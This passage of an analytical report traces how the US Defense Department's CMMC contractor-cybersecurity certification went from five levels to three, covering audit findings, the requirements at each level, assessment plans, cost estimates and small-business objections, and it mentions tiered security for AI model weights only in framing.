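# CMMC's change from five levels to three in 2021, and what it shows about tiered security schemes for AI

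## What was CMMC set up to fix?

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is how the US Department of Defense (DoD) checks that its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. DoD published the first version, CMMC 1.0, with five levels in January 2020 and announced a simpler version, CMMC 2.0, with three levels in November 2021. The three-level version began to enter contracts in November 2025, and in July 2026 DoD (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) suspended the next phase of the rollout, according to the department's *About CMMC*. The change to three levels is of some interest outside defense contracting because others are now designing tiered security schemes. RAND, a US research organization, has proposed five security levels for the weights of AI models, the files of learned numbers that a thief could copy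 and run.

DoD set up CMMC to check whether contractors were meeting a federal security standard they had promised in their contracts to follow. Many had not done so, and DoD had almost no way to tell which ones.

### The information and the firms that hold it

CMMC covers two kinds of information. The first, Federal Contract Information (FCI), is non-public information that the government provides, or that a firm generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule for a batch of boots would count. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the official definition in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). It excludes anything the government puts on public websites and the simple details it needs to process a payment.

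Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. National Law Review gives technical drawings as an example, which could include the drawing a machine shop uses to make a missile part. A rival who steals enough of these drawings can learn how the missile works without stealing any classified files.

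The firms that hold this information range from Boeing and Lockheed Martin to very small suppliers. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) repeats DoD's estimate of more than 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the September 2020 interim rule that put CMMC 1.0 into contract rules, gives a more exact count of 220,966 firms, made up of 212,657 prime contractors and 8,309 known subcontractors.

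A prime contractor holds a contract directly with DoD. It hires subcontractors, which often hire subcontractors of their own. DoD has no contract with the subcontractors, so it requires each firm to copy certain clauses into its agreements with the firms below it, an arrangement called flow-down. For instance, the day after the interim rule came out, Northrop Grumman's letter *Supply Chain Cybersecurity Compliance* (2020) alerted its suppliers to three new cybersecurity clauses. DoD used its own method to assess prime contractors, which could choose to use the same method on their subcontractors.

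DoD probably did not have a clear view of these chains. In planning the rollout of CMMC 1.0, it assumed about 100 subcontractors for every prime contractor, yet its procurement data listed only 8,309 subcontractors in total. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even if the first was only a planning assumption.

DoD also had no settled count of the firms that handle CUI. It reported in the interim rule that in fiscal years 2016 to 2018 it awarded contracts containing its CUI clause to an average of 39,204 firms a year, but said it could not estimate how many of them handled no CUI. A law firm's note on JD Supra about the November 2021 announcement attributes to DoD a figure of 12,000 to 16,000, out of more than 300,000 companies. In February 2022 David McKeown, DoD's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, told a public meeting that around 80,000 firms would need an outside assessment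 because of the CUI they held. That was double the previous estimate, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments*, and Edwards (2022), in *David McKeown*, reported the same figure of 80,000. About 140,000 more firms handled only FCI, according to PubKGroup's *All CUI-Handling DoD Contractors Will Need Assessments Under CMMC 2.0*.

The 2022 figures look the most trustworthy. They add up to about 220,000, which matches the count in the interim rule, and McKeown presented them as the result of further analysis. Federal News Network also cites a later DoD estimate that is close, with 76,000 firms needing an outside assessment. But an estimate that changes by a factor of five in a few months is a poor basis for planning inspections.

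### A promise in the contract

Before CMMC, contractors' main duty to protect CUI came from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. (DFARS is DoD's supplement to the general federal purchasing rules.) DoD finalized the clause in October 2016 and gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to comply. It requires contractors that hold CUI to provide "adequate security", report cyber incidents to DoD within 72 hours, and pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work involves CUI. A separate federal clause, also from 2016, sets 15 basic requirements for protecting FCI.

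For CUI, adequate security means at least meeting NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The DoD Office of Inspector General describes it as containing 110 security requirements in 14 categories. The requirements concern confidentiality, which means keeping CUI away from people who should not see it, not keeping a firm's systems running.

A security requirement is something a firm must do or have in place. One of the 110 requirements is multifactor authentication, meaning that users log in with something they have, such as a token, as well as something they know, such as a PIN. An assessment objective is one of the facts an assessor must establish before marking a requirement as met. NIST lists these objectives in a companion document, SP 800-171A. For multifactor authentication, the assessor must find that the firm has identified its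 privileged accounts (such as those of administrators), and that multifactor login protects local access to those accounts, network access to them, and network access to ordinary accounts. A firm that meets only three of these four objectives has not met the requirement. With minor exceptions, DoD's scoring gives no credit for partial work, as Mason and Salmon (2020) told contractors in *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment*.

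NIST SP 800-172, a supplement to SP 800-171, recommends 35 enhanced requirements for protecting CUI in critical programs or high-value assets. The likely attacker in these cases is an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-funded adversary that can attack in several ways, including cyberattacks, physical attacks and deception. SP 800-172 was still a draft, numbered 800-171B, when DoD wrote CMMC 1.0.

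Under the 7012 clause, firms vouched for their own security. DoD explained in the interim rule that by submitting an offer, a company attested that it would implement SP 800-171. The company could then write a system security plan, which describes how it meets each requirement, and plans of action for the requirements it did not yet meet, which had no enforceable timeline. A firm could therefore hold CUI and have the right documents with many of the 110 requirements unmet. Neither the 7012 clause nor the FCI clause provided for DoD to check compliance before awarding a contract.

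### What inspectors found

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit of whether contractors were protecting CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 firms that held contracts worth $1 million or more. The auditors excluded 17 because their contracts had expired or involved no CUI, or because the CUI stayed on government systems. They assessed the remaining nine and added one firm from an earlier audit to see whether it had fixed its problems. One of the ten appears in the audit only for a spill of classified information, so the network security findings cover nine firms.

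All nine had weaknesses. Seven did not enforce strong passwords, six were slow to deal with known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect CUI on removable media such as USB sticks. The audit is inconsistent on multifactor authentication. Its list of findings includes seven firms that did not enforce it, but the detailed text names all nine: two that did not use it to access their networks, and seven that had not put it on every workstation. A system administrator at one company explained this by calling multifactor authentication a financial hardship for small businesses, and an official at another thought that good physical security at the building made it unnecessary, although both companies had contracts that required it.

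The auditors also found that DoD contracting offices had no process for verifying that a firm's network met SP 800-171, either before an award or during the work. The offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI, and that uncertainty continued after CMMC 1.0 ended.

The nine firms were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole defense industry, and the DoD Office of Inspector General did not claim one. But it would be surprising for all nine to fail if most contractors were doing what they had promised.

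DoD's own assessors found more mixed results. In 2019 DoD set up the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), whose staff assess contractors against SP 800-171. Its director, King, wrote in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* that the first 16 assessments, all of very large companies, found strong programs that went beyond NIST's minimum. When the center turned to mid-sized and small firms in October 2019, it found companies that "may not have understood or implemented the requirements". By 12 June 2020 it had completed 53 of the 110 assessments planned for that fiscal year. Mason and Salmon listed incomplete multifactor authentication as the most common finding, followed by encryption that lacked federal validation and poorly written security plans. They gave no pass rates. The findings that worried them most included prime contractors that had not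 passed the 7012 clause on to their suppliers.

Private evidence from the same period looks worse. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* reports assessments in which no company had implemented every requirement and the average company had implemented 39 percent of them. These contractors knew about the clause and wanted to comply, so the average across all contractors was probably lower. The same report cites a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body. Fewer than 60 percent of respondents had read the clause, and about 45 percent had not read SP 800-171, so they could hardly vouch that they met it.

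The two accounts seem to conflict on large companies. In Cybersecurity Ventures' report, these companies had implemented nearly 60 percent of the requirements on average, far from exceeding the minimum. Part of the gap may come from which companies count as large, since DIBCAC began with the very biggest contractors, and part from what counts as compliance. Mason and Salmon explained that DIBCAC found a firm compliant if it had implemented the requirements or had a plan of action with a date for finishing, so a compliant firm could still be well short of implementing all 110.

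A later audit of research contractors by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that five did not control the use of removable media and four left user accounts active after long periods of disuse. The office again blamed contracting officers who did not verify compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that 65 percent of contractors in a 2026 survey were very or extremely confident that their self-reported score was accurate, down from 89 percent a year before, though the compliance vendor that commissioned the survey has an obvious interest in that result.

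This evidence does not show how much harm the gaps caused. The DoD Office of Inspector General counted 248 security incidents that 126 contractors reported to DoD from March 2015 to June 2018, ranging from data theft to lost laptops. Nobody has matched these incidents to unmet requirements. DoD largely assumed the link, which is plausible because a stolen password is much less useful to an attacker when the login also needs a token.

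### What certification was meant to add

CMMC has used three types of assessment to decide whether a firm meets its requirements. In a self-assessment, the firm checks itself and enters the result in a DoD supplier database. In a third-party assessment, an accredited private organization, which DoD calls a C3PAO, examines the firm. In a government assessment, the examiners are staff of DIBCAC, which is part of DoD's contract management agency, DCMA. According to DCMA, only DIBCAC may assess the C3PAOs themselves. CMMC 1.0 relied on C3PAOs at every level, while CMMC 2.0 uses all three types.

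DoD turned to private assessors mostly because its own staff could not visit all 220,000 or so contractors every three years. The interim rule also introduced a scoring method for SP 800-171, separate from CMMC. A firm starts from 110 points and subtracts a value for each requirement it has not implemented. DoD estimated that working out and submitting this score would take an employee 45 minutes and cost $74.31, assuming the firm already knew which requirements it had not met. DoD planned for its own staff to do about 200 document reviews and 110 deeper assessments a year. Over three years that comes to some 930 firms, or about 2 percent of the 39,204 that received contracts with the CUI clause in an average year.

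Congress had meanwhile required DoD, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, to develop a framework for contractor cybersecurity by 1 February 2020. The framework could include third-party certification. Under the version that DoD adopted, a firm needed a certificate no more than three years old before it could receive a contract that called for one. DoD considered requiring the certificate when firms submitted their bids, but feared that they would not have enough time to obtain it. It rejected waiting until after the award because a winner that then failed its assessment would hold up the whole supply chain. A firm had to meet every requirement of its level when it was assessed, and could no longer rely on a plan of action to fix gaps later. Subcontractors at every tier also needed certification, at a level that depended on the sensitivity of the information they received.

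DoD also wanted certification to cover more than compliance with the existing standard. It argued that SP 800-171 did not do enough against advanced persistent threats, and it added practices of its own, along with requirements for how thoroughly a firm documents and manages its security. The audits support the case for checking compliance much more strongly than the case for these additions. Firms were failing at multifactor authentication and encryption, which SP 800-171 already required, and adding requirements would not have helped a company that had yet to meet the existing ones. Neither the Inspector General nor DIBCAC had tested whether a firm that met all 110 requirements would still be too easy a target for a foreign intelligence service.

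## What did each of the five levels require?

The Department of Defense's model document, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2020), sets out the five levels. Version 1.0 is dated 30 January 2020. DoD reissued it in March as version 1.02, and its *CMMC Errata* (2020) lists the corrections. According to *CMMC v1 Model Published*, a page by the consultancy ITG, DoD said that it had changed nothing of substance. That seems right, since the practices and all the counts are the same in both versions. The most visible correction is to a table of capabilities (groups of related practices), which had only 40 of its 43 entries.

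Each level combined practices with maturity processes. A practice is one security requirement, such as limiting a system to authorized users or escorting visitors. A maturity process concerns how far a firm documents, manages, reviews and improves its security work. DoD sorted the 171 practices into 17 domains. Fourteen follow the categories of SP 800-171, and DoD added asset management, recovery (mostly backups) and situational awareness, which means keeping up with news of threats. The levels were cumulative, so a Level 3 firm also had to meet everything in Levels 1 and 2.

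| Level | DoD's names for the practices and the processes | Practices added | Practices in total | Maturity processes in total | Sources of the added practices | Information protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic cyber hygiene; Performed | 17 | 17 | 0 | The 15 federal safeguards for FCI, which SP 800-171 states as 17 requirements | FCI |
| 2 | Intermediate cyber hygiene; Documented | 55 | 72 | 2 | 48 from SP 800-171, 7 from elsewhere | None of its own; a step toward protecting CUI |
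| 3 | Good cyber hygiene; Managed | 58 | 130 | 3 | 45 from SP 800-171, 13 from elsewhere | CUI |
| 4 | Proactive; Reviewed | 26 | 156 | 4 | 11 from the draft of SP 800-172, 15 from elsewhere | CUI, against advanced persistent threats |
| 5 | Advanced/progressive; Optimizing | 15 | 171 | 5 | 4 from the draft of SP 800-172, 11 from elsewhere | CUI, against advanced persistent threats |

"Elsewhere" covers other standards and reference works, along with suggestions from industry and from within DoD. These sources supplied 46 custom practices, which have no counterpart in the FCI safeguards, SP 800-171 or the draft of SP 800-172. DoD's figure of 61 additional practices in the interim rule also includes the 15 from the draft.

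A firm whose practices and processes were at different levels received the lower of the two. Suppose a machine shop had all 130 Level 3 practices in place and a written policy for every domain, but no plan that assigned people and money to the work. It would have received a Level 2 certificate. Firms needed Level 3 to handle CUI, so the shop could not have won a contract that involved missile drawings, even though it had every security measure DoD wanted for protecting such drawings.

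### Which levels matched an existing duty

Level 1 was the only level that exactly matched existing requirements. Its 17 practices were the 15 basic safeguards that federal contractors with FCI already had to follow, and the number grew only because SP 800-171 splits some of them up. They include controlling who can enter the building and wiping old disks before throwing them away. A Level 1 firm could do all this without writing anything down. *DOD to Require Cybersecurity Certification in Some Contract Bids* (Lopez, 2020) reports that Katie Arrington, DoD's chief information security officer for acquisition, gave some everyday examples at the launch, including keeping antivirus software up to date and updating passwords. The antivirus example is a Level 1 practice, but the password example is not, because the model's password rules begin at Level 2.

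Level 3 required the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which any firm with CUI already had to implement under the 7012 clause, plus 20 custom practices and three maturity processes. *CMMC Levels 1-3*, by Stewart and Hoover, two engineers who helped design the model, sorts the 20 practices into six basic habits such as reviewing audit logs, six practices for spotting risks early, and a remainder aimed at common threats such as phishing and ransomware. A contractor that had done everything its contract required would therefore still have failed a Level 3 assessment if, say, it had no spam filter.

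Level 2 did not correspond to any existing duty. DoD assembled it from 65 of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 (17 carried up from Level 1 and 48 new ones) and seven custom practices. It left multifactor authentication for ordinary network logins and federally validated encryption to Level 3, although these were the two gaps its own assessors had reported most often. Level 2 required multifactor authentication only for maintenance logins from outside the network. A Level 2 certificate would therefore have been weak assurance that a firm could protect CUI, and DoD did not accept it for that purpose.

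Levels 4 and 5 added 41 practices, of which 15 came from the draft of SP 800-172 and 26 were custom. DoD took only some of the draft's requirements, "due to various considerations" that it did not specify. Its documents disagree slightly on the count: the interim rule attributes 13 of the Level 4 practices to the draft, and the model document attributes 11. By either count, most of the added practices came from outside any NIST standard for CUI, finished or in draft.

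It is also hard to tell from the model who would have needed Level 5 rather than Level 4. DoD gave both levels the same purpose, to protect CUI and reduce the risk from advanced persistent threats, and described Level 5 as adding "depth and sophistication". Under the interim rule, firms with CUI would need Level 3 or higher, depending on how sensitive the program or technology was, but the rule gave no test for choosing between Levels 4 and 5.

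### Incident response at each level

Incident response means noticing a break-in, containing it and recovering from it. The model's 13 practices in this domain show how much the steps between levels could vary in size.

Level 1 had no incident response requirements, so a firm that made boots and held only a delivery schedule could get its certificate without a procedure for handling a break-in.

Level 2 added five incident response practices. The firm had to be able to handle incidents from preparation through to recovery, detect and report suspicious events, sort them by seriousness, respond according to procedures it had written beforehand, and find the root cause afterwards. If an employee at the machine shop opened an infected attachment, someone had to notice, decide how bad it was, follow the procedure and work out how the email got through. Hoover named detecting events and finding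 root causes among the practices that DoD had added to SP 800-171. Level 2's two maturity processes also applied, so the shop needed a written incident response policy and a description of how it carried out each practice.

Level 3 added two more practices. The shop had to track and document incidents and report them to designated officials inside and outside the company, and it had to test its incident response, such as by rehearsing it. It also needed a plan that assigned staff and a budget to the work. The separate reporting duty in the 7012 clause still applied.

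Level 4 again added only two practices, but one of them was a security operations center capability that could support a response at any time. A firm with one IT employee can't provide that, so it would have had to hire a team or, more likely, pay an outside service. The other practice was to use knowledge of how particular attackers operate when planning a response. Firms at this level also had to measure whether their incident response worked and keep senior managers informed.

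Level 5 added four practices. The firm had to collect forensic data after an incident and protect it in transit. It had to respond in real time, both manually and automatically, to unusual activity that matched a known pattern of attack. It needed a response team that could investigate any location within 24 hours, in person or remotely. It also had to hold unannounced exercises. Besides these practices, all relevant parts of the company had to handle incidents in the same standardized way.

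The number of practices is therefore a poor guide to how hard a step was. In incident response, the two practices added at Level 4 would probably have cost the machine shop far more than the five added at Level 2. Access control added 4, 10, 8, 3 and 1 practices at Levels 1 through 5. Those through Level 3 were familiar measures, such as limiting failed logins and encrypting CUI on mobile devices, and the one added at Level 5 was to find and deal with unidentified wireless access points. Five domains, including physical protection and personnel security, had no new practices above Level 3, so a firm moving from Level 3 to Level 5 would have added only reviews, measurement and standardization in those areas.

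### Who designed the model, and why a ladder

The idea came from DoD's acquisition office, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), and DoD announced it in 2019. Two universities then did much of the work under DoD contracts. The model's copyright notice names Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center where Hoover and Stewart both worked, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. DoD took public comments on drafts from September to December 2019. It also took advice from a council that represents the defense industry.

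The designers built a maturity model, which ranks organizations on a scale by how developed their abilities are. An organization can use the scale to see where it stands and decide what to improve next. A scale with many steps suits that purpose, because each step should be within reach of the one below.

Hoover defended the ladder by describing the six most basic custom practices as "stepping stones of technical progression", and said that DoD wanted a model that would make firms more security conscious as well as protect CUI. Stewart argued that a firm with mature processes gets more consistent results and keeps up its security under stress, including during an attack. This is plausible, since even a careful office may stop making backups during a busy month. But they offered no data showing that firms that climb such a ladder end up more secure than firms that go straight to the standard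 they need.

Arrington gave a different reason at the launch: "Security is not one size fits all." A prime contractor might need Level 3 while a supplier that never handled CUI needed only Level 1. A firm could also certify just a segment of its network, so the machine shop could keep its missile drawings on a few separate computers and leave the rest of the business outside the Level 3 assessment.

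In the interim rule, DoD had to consider lighter alternatives for small businesses, including removing some or all of the 20 custom practices from Level 3 or moving them up to Level 4. It rejected both options because they would leave most firms with CUI exposed to the gaps these practices were meant to close, and because the step from Level 3 to Level 4 would become "more abrupt". The second reason is not very persuasive, since DoD already expected a small firm's one-time engineering costs to rise from $26,214 at Level 3 to $938,336 at Level 4.

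DoD also considered letting firms at Levels 4 and 5 choose some of their practices. Of the 26 new requirements at Level 4, a firm would have had to meet 15 fixed ones and any six of the other 11. Of the 15 at Level 5, it would have had to meet six fixed ones and any five of the other nine. DoD rejected this because two firms with the same certificate could then have had different protections, and a buyer would have learned less from the certificate.

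Arrington's argument and the engineers' argument do not support the same number of levels. If the level should fit the information, DoD needed one level for FCI, one for CUI, and perhaps a third for CUI that a foreign intelligence service would work hard to steal. Only the wish for gradual progress explains Level 2, and it is also the more natural explanation for splitting the top of the scale in two. Yet DoD did not expect to issue any contracts that called for Level 2. A firm could go directly from Level 1 to Level 3, and one that stopped at Level 2 would have paid for an assessment that qualified it for no more work than a Level 1 certificate did.

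### Assessments and the number of firms expected

At every level, the contractor chose and paid a C3PAO, which sent its findings to a new nonprofit accreditation body. That body accredited the C3PAOs, issued the certificates and heard disputes from firms that thought an assessor had made a mistake. Lopez reported that Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, acknowledged at the launch that no C3PAO was yet approved to do assessments.

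For Level 1, DoD considered letting firms upload documents to a secure website for an assessor to check remotely. It preferred visits, partly because small firms would get more useful feedback in person and would not have to send out proprietary material. It also wanted visits to help it physically identify the companies in its supply chain, which makes sense given how little it knew about its subcontractors. DoD did not consider self-assessment in its discussion of Level 1. That is understandable after the audits of 2018 and 2019, but those audits concerned firms with CUI, and the case for sending an outside assessor was always weaker for firms that held only delivery schedules.

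The interim rule gives the expected number of firms at each level only for small businesses, which made up 163,391 of the 220,966 known contractors and subcontractors. The table below shows these expected numbers over a seven-year rollout, along with the assessment time DoD assumed for a small firm. The assessment times exclude preparation, travel and follow-up.

| Level | Small firms expected | Share of small firms | Assessors per firm | Hours of assessment for each assessor |
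|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,992 | 60% | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 16,334 | 10% | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 48,999 | 30% | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.02% | 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.02% | 4 | 56 |

Multiplied together, these figures imply that Level 1 would have accounted for 60 percent of the small firms that needed an assessment but only about 8 percent of the assessors' hours. Level 3 would have taken more than 80 percent of the hours. Requiring visits at Level 1 therefore meant sending outside assessors to a very large number of firms, but the main strain on the assessment profession, which did not yet exist, would have come from Level 3.

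The 16,334 firms that DoD expected at Level 2 would be there by choice. DoD assumed, without giving evidence, that about a tenth of small businesses would use the level as a step toward Level 3. The estimate for Level 1 was also uncertain. Hoover said DoD thought around 80 percent of organizations would need only Level 1, while the interim rule put the figure at 60 percent of small firms.

If the same shares held for firms of all sizes, about 66,000 firms would have gone to Level 3, or 88,000 counting those that first stopped at Level 2. DoD's later estimates of how many firms needed an outside assessment because of CUI, 76,000 and 80,000, fall between these numbers. This lends the calculation some support, though the agreement would mean little if DoD used the same planning shares for its estimates.

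DoD expected far fewer firms at the top two levels. It wrote 41 of its 171 practices for these levels, where it expected 66 small businesses in seven years. Larger contractors would have added to that total, but DoD still described Level 4 as applying to a relatively small percentage of firms of any size. A stricter level for a few dozen firms can be worth having if they hold the designs a foreign government most wants, but it is harder to see why so few firms needed two levels. In January 2020, Arrington thought one or two of the first ten or so contract solicitations might call for Level 4 or 5. By September, DoD's rollout plan had no small firms at either level in the first year and two at each in the second.

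## What did industry object to, and what were the costs?

In the interim rule, DoD estimated that CMMC 1.0 would cost about $6.5 billion a year. The government would pay $8.9 million of this and contractors would pay the rest. The amounts are in 2016 dollars, and DoD used a 7 percent discount rate to convert the stream of future costs into an equal yearly sum. DoD left out what firms would spend on meeting SP 800-171, because their contracts already required it. Much of the argument over cost was about whether that spending should count.

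### What DoD expected firms to pay

DoD estimated what each level would cost a small firm, which it assumed would have simpler computer systems than a large one. It included one-time engineering costs (hardware, software and labor), annual engineering costs, and an assessment every three years. The assessment cost covers the firm's staff time and the C3PAO's fee and travel.

| Level | One-time engineering | Engineering each year | Each assessment | Average per year |
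|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $8,135 | $20,154 | $22,467 | $28,050 |
| 3 | $26,214 | $41,666 | $51,096 | $60,009 |
| 4 | $938,336 | $301,514 | $70,065 | $371,786 |
| 5 | $1,230,214 | $384,666 | $110,091 | $482,874 |

The averages in the last column spread the one-time costs over 20 years and the cost of each assessment over three. A firm's first year would therefore cost much more than its average year. At Level 3 it would pay about $119,000 within a few months ($26,214, $41,666 and $51,096). DoD used this higher figure in its yearly totals for the rollout, but it used the average to compare costs with revenue, and so found that Level 3 would take at most 1.2 percent of a small firm's revenue.

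That percentage also depends on which firms DoD considered. The smallest firm in its comparison for Levels 1 to 3 had $5 million in revenue. Many suppliers are smaller, including 28 percent of the electronics manufacturers surveyed by their trade association, IPC, in *CMMC Survey Results* (2021).

The rule doesn't include a matching price list for larger firms. DoD expected small firms to spend between $3.2 billion and $4.0 billion a year in years 7 to 10 of the rollout, so larger firms probably account for a big part of the $6.5 billion, though they make up only about a quarter of contractors. The two totals use different accounting, so we can't calculate the exact share.

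DoD's cost estimates contain some addition errors. At Level 3, DoD listed 24, 32 and 5 hours of work for each assessor but gave the total as 57 instead of 61. At Level 4, it gave a total of 69 for hours that add up to 85. Correcting the errors would raise the C3PAO's bill by about $1,700 at Level 3 and $7,000 at Level 4, which is small compared with the other costs.

The yearly engineering cost at Level 3 is a bigger problem. DoD described it as fees and labor for renewing technology, but did not explain in the rule why this would cost $41,666 every year when the original work cost $26,214. It makes up more than two-thirds of the Level 3 average, so the total depends heavily on a number that readers can't check.

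### The cost that DoD left out

DoD left the cost of implementing SP 800-171 out of its estimate because, it said, contractors "should have already implemented" the standard and paid for it. For the same reason, DoD counted no engineering cost at Level 1, where every practice came from the existing safeguards for FCI.

Suppose the machine shop with the missile drawings needs a Level 3 certificate. If it already meets all 110 requirements, its first-year cost would be about $119,000, according to DoD's figures. If it still has to meet most of them, it must pay for that work too.

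The best evidence on what such work costs comes from Scott Singer, president of CyberNINES, which sells compliance help to small manufacturers. In *Statement of Scott Singer* (2021), he told a House subcommittee that his last 33 small clients were on average about 34 percent of the way to meeting SP 800-171, with an average score of -105 on a scale from -203 to 110. He put the cost of compliance for very small firms like these at around $130,000, but did not specify whether this included the assessment. If it did not, subtracting DoD's $26,214 for the new practices and processes leaves about $104,000 for unfinished SP 800-171 work. If it did, subtracting the C3PAO's fee as well leaves about $75,000.

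| First-year cost at Level 3 | Shop that already meets SP 800-171 | Shop about a third of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| New practices and processes, one-time cost | $26,214 | $26,214 |
| First year of recurring engineering | $41,666 | $41,666 |
| Staff time for the assessment | $22,479 | $22,479 |
| C3PAO's fee and travel | $28,616 | $28,616 |
| Unfinished SP 800-171 work | $0 | $75,000 to $104,000 |
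| Total | about $119,000 | about $194,000 to $223,000 |

The second column is rough because it combines DoD's estimates with one consultant's. It suggests that the omitted work would add between 60 and 90 percent to the shop's first-year bill.

Singer made the gap between his figures and DoD's look larger than it was. He compared his $130,000 with DoD's $26,214 for engineering and $28,616 for the C3PAO, about $55,000 in total, but left out DoD's figures for recurring engineering and the firm's own staff time. With those included, DoD's first-year figure is only about $11,000 below his.

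Singer's argument about the burden on very small firms was better supported. One client in Minnesota had six employees, three machines and expected revenue of $875,000. Singer thought compliance would take 10 percent of the firm's revenue over three years. DoD's own prices add up to about $202,000 over the same period, or nearly 8 percent of revenue if sales stay flat, excluding any spending on SP 800-171.

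The argument for leaving out the older costs is that firms had already agreed to them. DoD had required SP 800-171 since the end of 2017, and firms that ignored it could underbid firms that paid to comply. Even Singer, who thought DoD's cost model was unrealistic, told the subcommittee that companies should have been further along by then. Jonathan Williams, a lawyer for small contractors, made the same point about the FCI safeguards and advised his clients to prepare for Level 1 whatever happened to CMMC.

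DoD supported this argument with evidence that many firms were behind. In a 2017 Aerospace Industries Association questionnaire, only 38 to 54 percent of respondents had implemented certain requirements, including at least ten of the 110. Of the firms that DoD's own assessment center, DIBCAC, had assessed on site, 36 percent could show that they met all 110. DoD acknowledged that the industry surveys were small. But the on-site figure is hard to dismiss, because DIBCAC had started with the largest contractors, which should have been the best prepared.

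This evidence is a good reason to check compliance, but it also shows that DoD's cost model fits only a minority of firms. DoD justified the rule on the grounds that most contractors had not implemented SP 800-171, then estimated the rule's cost as if they all had. That is a reasonable way to measure what a new rule adds to existing duties, but it is a poor way to predict how many firms will stop selling to DoD, because those that stay have to pay the full cost of compliance.

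The argument that compliance was overdue also can't justify the $6.5 billion, because DoD had already excluded the overdue work from that figure. The figure covered only the cost of assessments and of requirements that DoD itself had added.

DoD may also have misjudged the cost of complying with SP 800-171 before CMMC. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms' interests within the federal government, objected in its *Letter to DOD* (2016) to the earlier rule that brought the standard into contracts. It thought DoD had underestimated both the number of small businesses affected and the cost of compliance. If the office was right, both the earlier estimate and the one for CMMC left out part of the cost.

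### Prices and reimbursement

Small firms made many of their complaints at the House Committee on Small Business hearing on 24 June 2021, where Singer and Williams testified (*CMMC Implementation*, 2021). All four witnesses came from industry, and nobody from DoD testified in response.

Michael Dunbar, who ran a six-person company selling fuel and lubricants, spoke for an association of small contractors. He said that some firms expected to spend more than $100,000 preparing for Level 3, and that he had heard of assessment prices above $150,000 for a company of 50 people. DoD had estimated that a small firm would pay its C3PAO $28,616. Dunbar's assessment figure was secondhand, and only two C3PAOs had yet passed their own assessments, so there was hardly a market to set prices. He also acknowledged that most of his business was in commercial off-the-shelf products, and DoD had exempted contracts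 exclusively for such products.

Scott Fitzgerald, a congressman from Wisconsin, told a House Committee on Small Business (2021) hearing that he had heard compliance costs ranged from $10,000 to $1 million. A range that wide was useless to a firm setting a budget, and it also helped dishonest consultants. Tina Wilson, who ran a staffing company, warned of "audit imposters" who charged thousands of dollars for certifications they had no authority to give.

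IPC had better data, though still from a small sample: a survey of 108 manufacturers that planned to seek certification within five years. Of those that gave a figure, 75 percent expected to spend $100,000 or less on preparation, and about half expected no more than $50,000. DoD's figures for Level 3 imply about $90,000 in the first year without the C3PAO's fee, so many of these firms expected to spend less than DoD estimated. They may have been closer to compliance than Singer's clients, or they may not yet have understood what Level 3 involved.

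IPC's headline findings don't always match its survey answers. In its summary, a majority were willing to spend more than $50,000, but the answers add up to 37 percent. IPC's press release, *Industry Survey Finds U.S. Electronics Manufacturers May Exit the Defense Market* (2021), led with the 24 percent who thought CMMC might force them out of defense work. Only 2 percent had called this very likely, and 22 percent somewhat likely. The release also put the share expecting CMMC to weaken the industrial base at 33 percent. In the survey, 16 percent expected this and 43 percent expected CMMC to strengthen the base. The 33 percent seems to include another 17 percent who thought it would help some suppliers and hurt others.

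The survey still gives some reason to worry about firms leaving. Among respondents who named a cost that might make them reconsider defense work, 46 percent put it at $100,000 or less, which is below DoD's first-year cost estimate for Level 3.

Firms also wanted to know whether they could get the money back. DoD planned to treat the expense as an allowable cost, which a contractor may include when it charges the government for its costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a business lobby, asked for full reimbursement in its comment on the interim rule. Singer explained that allowable costs would do little for his clients because most small manufacturers don't have contracts that reimburse their costs. They compete for orders from larger contractors, and a shop that raises its prices to cover compliance may lose the order to one that has already paid for it or is willing to take the risk.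 In IPC's survey, half of respondents expected to recover their costs through DoD contracts and a third were unsure.

The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Submits Comments on DOD Draft Cybersecurity Model* (2019) had raised the lack of clarity about reimbursement before DoD issued the interim rule. It also recommended that DoD take public comments before adopting the model as a rule. DoD had invited comments on drafts of the model, but it issued the rule without a prior comment period, citing urgent and compelling reasons. The rule took effect on 30 November 2020, the day comments on it were due.

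Neither DoD nor industry could show what the spending would achieve. DoD cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, but did not estimate how much of that CMMC would prevent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DoD to let outsiders study anonymized assessment results to find out whether certification reduced the theft of CUI. Such a study would be more useful than another survey of expected costs.

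### Passing an assessment

Under CMMC 1.0, firms had to meet every requirement on the day of the assessment, which Singer thought unrealistic. In the industrial quality audits he knew, a company could pass with minor findings as long as it fixed them. He proposed a provisional certificate for firms that fell short only on low-risk requirements, and Dunbar wanted firms to have a plan of action after the assessment.

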